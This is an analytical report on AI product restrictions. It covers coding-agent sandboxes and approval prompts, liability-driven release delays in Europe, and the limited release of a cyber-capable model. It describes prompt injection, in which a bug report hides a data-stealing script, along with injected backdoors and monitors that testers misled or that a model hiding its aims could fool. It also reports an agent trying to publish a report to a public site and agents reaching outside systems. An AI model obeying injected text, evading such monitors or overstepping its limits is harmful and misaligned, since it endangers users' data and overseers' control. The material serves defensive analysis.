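Such a limit would differ from most of the caps described above in other ways. It would count suspicious requests more heavily than ordinary ones, so a user whose prompts kept setting off a classifier would reach it long before a programmer with a large but harmless project. Reaching it would lead to a review, which the user could not avoid by buying credits or a more expensive plan. It would apply at night as well as at peak hours. The developer would raise it after improving its safeguards or learning more about the customer, not when new chips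 arrived.

Neither company's documentation includes figures on how much misuse its limits prevent. Anthropic's Evaluation tier comes closest to a security measure, because it restricts organisations that Anthropic knows little about, at any hour. But the limits rise automatically as an organisation builds a usage history, so an attacker can get higher limits by behaving normally for a while.

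## Sandbox and network-off defaults in coding agents

A coding agent's default settings limit what the model can do on a computer, rather than how much a customer can use it. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both began with restrictive defaults. Both companies have since let users loosen them, partly because constant interruptions prevent the long unattended jobs that customers want.

### How a coding agent can cause damage

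Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The model replies with a command, such as one that opens a file. Software on the programmer's computer or a cloud machine runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. The agent may repeat this hundreds of times. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, these tools run commands with the same permissions as the user, so an agent without a sandbox can delete or send whatever the user could.

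Some of the damage comes from plain mistakes. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices, where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. (An automatic check stopped it.)

The other danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. The model receives both this material and the user's request as text, and may follow the hidden instructions. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report with instructions to run a short script. The script looks like a way to reproduce the bug, but it sends information about the user's latest change to the attacker's server.

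File isolation limits the folders an agent can change, and sometimes those it can read. An agent that makes a mistake can then ruin its current project but not the rest of the computer. Network isolation stops the agent from contacting other machines, so it can't load hostile web pages or send stolen data out. NVIDIA considers both necessary, because an agent that can write outside its folder may change a file that the computer later runs outside the sandbox. An approval prompt makes the agent wait for a person's permission before it acts.

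Isolation does little to stop an agent from writing bad code inside the project. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) identifies a backdoor, a hidden way into the finished program, as one possible result of prompt injection. An agent can write one without leaving its folder or using the network, and the backdoor takes effect when the programmer accepts the work. OpenAI therefore shows users every changed line. It also trained the model behind Codex to ignore injected instructions, and the model did so in 98% of test cases.

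### Codex and the internet

OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex on 16 May 2025. Each task ran in its own container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers with a copy of the user's code. The container could use the internet during setup to download the libraries the project needed, but lost the connection before the model started work.

On 3 June, 18 days later, OpenAI let users give the agent internet access, according to an update to its *Introducing Codex* (2025). *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) quotes Altman's announcement that access was "off by default" and that there were "complex tradeoffs". Users can give an environment access to the whole internet or only to a list of sites, and they can block requests that submit data. One ready-made list covers sites where programmers commonly download software. The security company PromptArmor warns that even this list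 leaves ways to steal data, which researchers have demonstrated.

In May, OpenAI had said that an agent without internet access couldn't help a malicious user knock websites offline or break into other computers. After the June change, such a user could turn the internet on. OpenAI's remaining defences against misuse were monitoring and training the model to refuse malicious requests. In one of its tests, the model refused 97% of malware requests. Keeping the network off by default still protected honest users from accidents and prompt injection.

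Codex also runs on users' own computers. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it has no network access there by default, can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders, and has to ask before going further. For projects without version control, which lets programmers undo changes, OpenAI recommends starting Codex in read-only mode. Web searches return stored copies of pages instead of live ones, which reduces exposure to prompt injection. These details fit a concern about accidents and attacks very well. But a user can turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts with a single option, which OpenAI nicknamed "yolo" and marks "not recommended".

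### Claude Code and the approval prompt

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In October 2025, Anthropic added an optional sandbox to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents it as a response to risks such as prompt injection, which could lead Claude to delete files. Users specify which folders and network addresses Claude Code can reach, so it asks for permission less often (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal testing. But users had to reconfigure the sandbox for each new capability, and many chose to skip the permission checks altogether.

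Anthropic previewed a different solution, auto mode, in March 2026. A safeguard classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In late October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans and email Enterprise administrators before changing their accounts' default.

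OpenAI introduced a similar option, Auto-review, in April 2026, but kept the sandbox. A second model reviews only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without any review. The second model approved 713 of the remaining 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so people faced three interruptions instead of 720.

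| Product | Default | How a user can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud | No internet while the agent works | Allow chosen sites or the whole internet |
| Codex on the user's computer | No network; changes only in the project and temporary folders; prompts for anything more | Add exceptions, use Auto-review, or remove the sandbox and prompts |
| Claude Code before August 2026 | A prompt for every file change and command | Add exceptions, use auto mode, or skip permission checks |
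| Claude Code since August 2026 (Pro, Max and Team) | A classifier checks each action | Skip permission checks |

### Whether people read the prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier put the figure at roughly 93%. It takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. But most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, just as OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude proposes is better evidence, and it suggests that they do read when the question seems worth their time.

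Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is stronger evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work on a coding task. At one point, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught just six that auto mode missed. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

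The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. But the gap is so wide that more careful users would probably still do worse than auto mode.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also looked only at flagged sessions, so the percentages don't show how often such actions occur overall in either mode.

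Both companies acknowledge that their automatic checks sometimes fail. Anthropic's auto mode missed 12% of the attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it against them. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of the test cases in which an agent went too far on its own initiative. They warn against treating the reviewer as "a guarantee of security", because testers had misled it into approving commands, and a model that deliberately hid its aims could make a harmful request look harmless.

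For prompt injection, the model can matter more than the permission setting. In tests Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks off, which left little for auto mode to prevent. The setting made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Anthropic paid for this comparison with its competitor, and OpenAI has since changed Auto-review.

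### Which motives fit

Scarce compute is a poor explanation for any of these defaults. A sandbox on a user's laptop doesn't reduce OpenAI's compute use, and the automatic reviewers require extra compute. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it also stopped charging subscribers on those plans for the tokens the classifier uses.

Approval prompts save some compute, because an agent waiting for a click isn't using the model. But Anthropic previewed auto mode in the same month that it tightened its peak-hour limits, when it was very short of capacity. A company that relied on prompts to ration compute would be unlikely to start removing them during a shortage. Unattended work can also use a great deal of compute. According to Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop*, OpenAI reported in late 2026 that an active Codex session in the cloud used 3.7 times as many tokens a day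 as one on a user's own computer, although users may send their bigger jobs to the cloud.

Anyone can switch off most of these limits without paying more or proving who they are, so the companies can't be using them to charge more for fewer restrictions, and the defaults can't be meant mainly to stop criminals. They can still protect customers from accidents and from attacks by others. This also helps the companies commercially, since a customer who loses a database may cancel the subscription.

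OpenAI and Anthropic use similar controls internally, which is evidence that they think the controls are useful. OpenAI writes that when its own staff use Codex, it keeps the agent "inside clear technical boundaries" through network rules and centrally managed settings. Anthropic makes auto mode the default for its own employees. After agents under test reached outside systems in 2026, OpenAI went further and began training its most capable models without any internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

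The product motive is just as well documented, because the engineers wrote about it. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* says that in September 2025 Codex had no sandbox on Windows, and users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Wiesen found the approvals "inefficient and pesky", and noted that people use Codex to avoid tedious work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* similarly says that the old default was safe but that users couldn't start a large task "and walk away".

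Unlike most restrictions, a sandbox makes the product more useful, because an agent that can't reach anything valuable needs less supervision. Anthropic says its engineers have put more effort into containment, which includes sandboxes, than into any other way of limiting the damage agents can do. This work was expensive, but it is weak evidence of concern for safety, since the company could expect to earn the money back from customers who leave their agents running for longer.

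### Who takes responsibility

OpenAI and Anthropic set the defaults but leave most decisions about changing them to individual users. An organisation's administrator can also choose the Claude Code default for everyone there, or turn auto mode off. OpenAI lets administrators impose some limits that override users' own settings. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes Codex as running commands "with limits you control".

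Users who have that control also have responsibilities. OpenAI told users at launch that it was "essential" to review all the agent's code before using it. PromptArmor likewise says that users of the cloud version are responsible for configuring its network access. Anthropic still recommends that people check Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

These instructions cover what users should check, but who has to pay for a loss depends on the customer's contract and local law. In practice, the user or someone the user works for is harmed first. If a freelancer turns on internet access to save time, a hidden instruction on a web page could make the agent send a client's passwords to a thief. The client would suffer the loss and probably blame the freelancer. OpenAI could point out that internet access was off until the freelancer turned it on, and that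 it had warned of this risk, but the client never saw the warning and had no say in the setting.

A default that users can disable still works as a safeguard for the many people who never change it, even though it may also shift blame to those who do. Making the limit optional is also well justified, because some projects need the internet and programmers usually know their own projects better than OpenAI does.

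However, a developer can often predict when users will disable a default. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. As of June 2026, 43% had written exceptions broad enough to let Claude run almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizeable minority of people doing the same inside OpenAI, and one colleague had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with no limits. It isn't reasonable to blame ordinary users for bypassing the prompts when even an AI company's staff do so.

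A looser default can therefore be safer than a strict one. Let *q* be the share of sessions that keep the default, *d* the average harm in those sessions, and *u* the average harm in sessions with no protection. The overall average harm is *q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *u*. Suppose a strict default has *d* = 1 and *u* = 20, and 75% of sessions keep it. The average harm is 5.75. A looser default with *d* = 2 that 95% of sessions keep lowers the average to 2.9. But if only 78% of sessions keep the looser default, the average is 5.96, slightly worse than with the strict one.

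Anthropic's case for auto mode is better than this example, because its experiment suggests that auto mode is safer than prompts even for people who had kept them. It is less clear how many people who had turned prompts off will switch to auto mode. Anthropic left existing choices in place when it changed the default, though it said some users might see a single message inviting them to switch. People who had deliberately turned off every check may be the least likely to accept.

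Auto mode also changes who is responsible for an error. With a prompt, Anthropic could say that the user had approved the command. In auto mode, a classifier that Anthropic built and chose as the default makes the decision, and the user may never see the command. A company mainly concerned with avoiding blame would have kept the prompts, since a record of the user's approval is useful in a dispute even if the user wasn't paying attention. Giving up that record suggests that Anthropic cared more about longer unattended work, or fewer accidents, than about shifting the blame.

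## Releases delayed or limited by law and lawsuits

The law affects where and when developers release their models, and who pays if a model does harm. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the European Union later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the United Kingdom was 7%.

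### What GovAI found

GovAI's researchers identified 68 delays and non-releases and used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each. (They seem to have counted a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to roughly 68.) They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of compute, limited language support or a product that wasn't ready.

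The biggest legal obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The EU's rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has kept a very similar law since leaving. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate of delays to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators who took longer to explain how the rules apply to language models. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models.

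GovAI's researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act, the EU's separate law on artificial intelligence, had delayed any releases, though some people had suspected it. OpenAI launched a new voice mode for ChatGPT in the UK but not the EU in October 2024 (Taylor Wessing, 2024). CEPA, a think tank, pointed out that the Act restricts systems that recognise emotions, which a voice model might do, but that restriction did not apply until February 2025. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after GovAI's data end. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could still create barriers.

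Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest overall rate of the four companies. They all face the same European law, so the law alone can't explain the difference. Meta wanted to train on its European users' posts, which brought it into conflict with regulators. It probably also lost less by holding releases back, because it didn't sell access to its models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic lost subscriptions while Europeans waited.

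Anthropic made EU customers wait 71 days for Claude 3 Opus on its website in 2024, while the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark scores. European software developers could use it through the API from the first day. Data protection is a more plausible explanation for the delay than fear of misuse or a shortage of chips. A company that runs a consumer website is directly responsible to each visitor for how it handles their messages, while a business that builds on the API takes on much of that responsibility for its own customers. Fear of misuse is an unlikely reason because criminals could also have used the API, and a chip shortage doesn't fit well because API requests use chips too.

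The reliability of GovAI's figure of 56 cases depends partly on how truthful the companies are, because public explanations of a delay often come from the developer, which would rather blame a regulator than its own unfinished software. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, omitted GovAI's word "tentatively" when reporting the 56 cases. In the percentages, a short delay also counts the same as a permanent absence, and a minor model the same as a flagship. UK customers never had to wait for the highest-ranked model. GovAI's study received extensive feedback but has not had formal peer review.

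Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies had become better at complying and more eager to sell everywhere, and that regulators had clarified the rules. It also thinks American national security policy, which led to export controls on two of Anthropic's models, may now be a greater obstacle for Europeans than regulation.

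### Why Meta kept multimodal Llama models out of the EU

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which handles images, audio and video as well as text. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

Meta wanted to train its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Writing for Meta in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) explained that the company relied on "legitimate interests". To use this basis, a company must have a lawful purpose and need the data to achieve it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. It doesn't need their consent, but they can object. Someone who posted holiday photographs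 in 2012 could hardly have expected to help train a language model, so regulators had to consider whether a notice and an objection form gave that person enough protection.

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, about the plan in March 2024. From 22 May it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. It then paused the training at the DPC's request, and the DPC (2024) welcomed the pause on 14 June. Fratta wrote that without local data Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience" and so couldn't launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the moment.

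The DPC asked the board of European data protection regulators for a formal opinion in September and received it in December. Meta then gave users a longer notice period and an easier objection form, removed identifying details from some of the data, and added filters to the model's output. The DPC (2025) lists these changes and says Meta planned to start training on 27 May 2025, 14 months after it first told the regulator about its plan. Meta's complaint about unpredictability had some basis, because although the law hadn't changed, for most of that time nobody could say with confidence how it applied to language models.

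Still, a dispute over training on Europeans' posts is a weak reason to withhold a finished model from European companies. Meta said it would release its next text-only Llama model in the EU, although the dispute covered written posts too. It also planned to launch the multimodal model in the UK, where the Information Commissioner's Office had also asked for a pause in training, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). Meta said it saw less uncertainty in the UK, and GovAI's later findings agree. Photographs may also raise harder legal questions than text, because they can identify people who never opened an account.

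Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies rights to the multimodal models to people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but exempts the end users of a finished product. Under Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based elsewhere may build a product with the model, including with staff in its EU office, and sell it in the EU. A company in Boston can therefore sell people in Lyon a photo app that a Lyon company isn't allowed to build.

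This arrangement does not improve privacy for the people in the photographs. It may reduce Meta's legal exposure by avoiding direct licensing of the model to European developers. It also places most of the burden on European companies, which can complain to their governments. *Why OpenAI's Voice Mode, Meta's Llama and Apple's AI won't be coming to Europe yet* (Davies, 2024) reported that experts blamed EU regulation for such absences but thought they could also be a tactic to slow down the rules. Meta could have chosen these terms either out of legal caution or to put pressure on regulators.

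Meta's chatbots reached the EU 18 months after they reached the United States, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. In August 2026 Meta still listed the EU exclusion for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. But Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, another multimodal model, that month under the Apache 2.0 licence. This standard open-source licence doesn't exclude any country, so Meta no longer seems to think that European law requires it to withhold this kind of model. The older models may still carry the exclusion only because Meta hasn't bothered to revise their terms.

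### Restrictions that followed a lawsuit or official action

Elsewhere the legal pressure is easier to date.

| Product | Legal pressure | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Late March 2023: order from the data protection authority | OpenAI blocks Italian users until 28 April 2023 |
| Character.AI | October 2024: first lawsuit over a teenager's death; September 2025: federal inquiry | 29 October 2025: company announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
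| Sora | Early October 2025: copyright owners object; later that month, Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate complains | 3 October: OpenAI promises owners more control; 16 October: it blocks videos of King |

Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI had collected personal data for training and to the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users and reopened the service four weeks later with an age check, fuller privacy information and a form for people who didn't want OpenAI to train on their data. *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) notes that the company said it had "addressed or clarified" the authority's concerns. OpenAI lifted the restriction when it had dealt with the legal problem, even though ChatGPT could write phishing emails as well as it could before the block. This is what one would expect if liability was the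 motive.

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. After her 14-year-old son killed himself, Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional relationship. Other families sued later, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. The following month, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

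Character.AI lost business by turning away loyal teenage users, but keeping them had also become expensive, so the decision is weak evidence of a safety motive. The restriction still protects teenagers, whatever the company's reason. Its age limit suggests legal pressure, because a lonely 19-year-old may be as vulnerable as a 17-year-old, but parents, courts and regulators are much more concerned about harm to children.

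OpenAI responded to copyright owners much faster. When it launched Sora, its app for making and sharing AI videos, on 30 September 2025, owners had to ask OpenAI to keep their characters out. Users quickly made videos of famous cartoon characters, and three days later Sam Altman promised owners more control, under a system closer to requiring their permission in advance. On 16 October OpenAI stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. No court had ruled on Sora, but Disney and Universal had sued Midjourney in June over its images of their characters.

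The strength of the legal claims probably explains the difference in speed better than the seriousness of the harm does. A film studio has lawyers on staff and an established right to its characters, whereas Garcia had to persuade a court that a chatbot's maker could be liable at all.

### How liability can make a safeguard profitable

A developer that ignores harm to others will release any model it expects to profit from. Suppose a release would earn the developer *v* and has probability *p* of causing harm *h* to others. If the developer has to pay for all of that harm, it will release the model only when *v* > *p* × *h*. A developer that cared about the victims as much as about its own money would apply the same rule.

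Suppose a chatbot would earn $10 million and has a 10% chance of causing $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so a company that must pay for it won't release the chatbot as it stands. If a $3 million safeguard reduces the chance of harm to 2%, expected damages fall to $4 million, and the company can release the chatbot with the safeguard and still expect to make $3 million. Without liability, the company would skip the safeguard because adding it would only reduce profit. A restriction that a company adopts out of fear of lawsuits can therefore be a real safety measure.

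Meta's conduct in Brazil suggests how much enforcement matters. Brazil's data protection law resembles the GDPR, but Meta notified Europeans directly about its training plans, while Brazilians could learn of the change only from its online privacy centre. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) reports that Brazil's regulator suspended the new policy and, after several rounds of negotiation, lifted the suspension once Meta had made improvements. Meta AI launched there in October 2024. Meta could have sent Brazilians the same notices from the start, which suggests that concern for users was not its main reason for sending them to Europeans.

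Regulators can sometimes get developers to change their practices without delaying a release. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit to abide by data protection laws* reports that ten companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had improved their data protection practices or agreed to do so after the ICO scrutinized them.

Liability can also make a company too cautious. A developer may have to pay for all the harm its model does but receives only part of the benefit, since customers keep the rest. If a model would earn $10 million, save its users another $50 million and cause $20 million of harm, a fully liable company would withhold it even though people as a whole would gain. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays in access when they design rules. Věra Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work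 on the GDPR, was more willing to accept delays. CEPA quotes her as saying that products might arrive "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else", but that "we want to be sure".

### Harms too diffuse or too large for a court

Companies seldom have to pay for all the harm they cause. If victims can recover only a fraction *f* of it, the company compares *v* with *p* × *f* × *h*. With the chatbot above, if *f* is 0.3, the safeguard cuts the damages the company expects to pay from $6 million to $1.2 million. The $4.8 million saving is more than the safeguard's $3 million cost, so the company still adds it. If *f* is 0.15, the safeguard saves only $2.4 million, and the company releases the chatbot without it.

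Small harms to many people are the least likely to reach a court. If a model costs a million people $5 each, the total is $5 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $5. A regulator can act for all of them at once, and under the GDPR it can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. People may not even know they have a complaint. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that the ICO found many developers don't sufficiently understand whether their training data contain personal information. If a developer can't find a person's data, that person will have trouble getting it removed, let alone proving damage.

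Regulators can enforce privacy law, but the misleading articles that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 often have no identifiable victim with a legal claim. A voter who believed one would have to show which model wrote it, that it affected the election, and how that harmed them.

Even when a harm is clearly within a regulator's powers, the threat of punishment may not prevent it, and the regulator may act only after it happens. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating in January 2026 after people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, according to Heywood and Znaty. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation in February.

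A company can't pay more in damages than it owns plus whatever its insurance covers, so liability may give it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and no insurance, and its model has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, perhaps by helping someone start a pandemic. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's expected damages are at most $100 million, so it would release the model for a profit of $1 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $2.5 billion to the public but only $50 million to the company. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and the problem is worse for a start-up with few assets.

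This calculation leaves out some reasons for restraint. Executives would lose their careers and reputations in a catastrophe, and might be among its victims. A developer could also face large claims over smaller accidents that give warning of a bigger one. But the calculation also assumes that a court would hold the developer responsible, when it might blame the person who released the pathogen. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers would cover. To make developers take the rest of the risk into account, a government would have to require safeguards before release, because it could not rely on damages afterwards.

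## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5: the dispute over safety and compute in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public, saying the model was too good at breaking into computer systems. Nine weeks later it released a model of the same class to everyone. Anthropic was badly short of chips that spring, so rivals, officials and some journalists suspected that the shortage influenced the decision more than the danger did.

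### A leak, then a limited release

Anthropic's reasons for restricting access first became public by accident in late March, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed close to 3,000 of its unpublished files, including a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic described the model in the draft as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic planned to give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their code before attackers had similar tools.

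The draft also discussed cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that the company was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic had therefore written down both explanations, danger and cost, almost two weeks before announcing the restriction.

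On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to members of a new programme. Its *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered members up to $100 million in free credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The terms limited use of the model to cybersecurity.

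In its *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, Anthropic wrote that it had withheld the model "largely" because of its cyber skills. It did not mention the cost of serving the model in that explanation. Companies cut sentences from drafts for many reasons, but the draft's sentence about cost would have given critics a ready answer.

A small group of unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

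### How dangerous the model was

Anthropic's safety explanation holds only if Mythos Preview is unusually capable, not just well publicized. The company reported that in its own tests the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, and finding them can help defenders repair software or help attackers break in.

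Britain's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview, partly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

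The simulated company was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers had also told the model to attack and connected it to the network. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but they couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The AI Security Institute later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

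Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found two reasons to discount the benchmark comparison. Some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others were so easy for both models that they couldn't reveal a difference.

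Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already described to it.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that AI tools had reportedly scanned before, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that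 it did better than the earlier tools.

Even so, Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that wide access would probably have forced organisations to patch their software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Anthropic's stated reason therefore had a sound basis, although this does not show that Anthropic acted on it.

In February, Anthropic also made most of its staff wait 24 hours to use an early version of the model while it checked whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It had never done this before. The delay was short, but Anthropic did not publicize it at the time, so it was probably not trying to impress customers or journalists.

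### A restriction that Anthropic's own rules did not require

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It later stated in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) and the automation of research. It judged the catastrophic risks low overall. It wrote, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It assessed cyberattacks in a separate part of the card. The policy therefore would have allowed Anthropic to put Mythos Preview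 on general sale on 7 April.

Anthropic deserves some credit for restricting the model when its policy did not require it to, and for saying so, when it might have looked better by letting readers assume that the policy had worked. But the policy also set no conditions for ending the restriction. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer Mythos-level capabilities to all its users once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. It did not have to define "strong enough" in advance or let anyone else decide when it had met that standard. It could have dropped the restriction early to win customers without violating its policy.

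According to the footnote, the policy did not require the restriction, so Anthropic also cannot give its critics the simplest answer, which would be to point to a threshold and a test result. Outsiders instead have to judge its motive from its circumstances, which in April 2026 included a severe shortage of computing power.

### The case for cost, scarcity and marketing

The best document supporting the critics is Anthropic's own draft, because a company has no reason to exaggerate how expensive its product is to run. The model's price also supports their case. The Economist, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026), noted that Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6 and inferred that the model put far more strain on its infrastructure. Anthropic was already limiting subscribers at peak hours, and a general release of a model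 that needed much more compute would have made the shortage worse.

The price may also reflect what customers will pay, since JPMorganChase would probably pay a lot to find vulnerabilities in its software before criminals did. Still, the price and the draft together are strong evidence that Anthropic could not easily have served Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

OpenAI told investors that Anthropic's problem was a lack of computing power, according to Adepu in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and investors, so it gains if investors think Anthropic can't serve its best model. Outsiders already knew about the shortage, so OpenAI's opinion adds little.

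*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes a different charge from Altman, who described Anthropic's message as "incredible marketing", in which a company announces that it has built a bomb and offers to sell a bomb shelter for $100 million. The article calls this "fear-based marketing". The figure matches, perhaps by chance, the credits Anthropic was giving Glasswing's members. Altman's own company had also begun to do what he was criticising. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would release a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking abilities to vetted users only.

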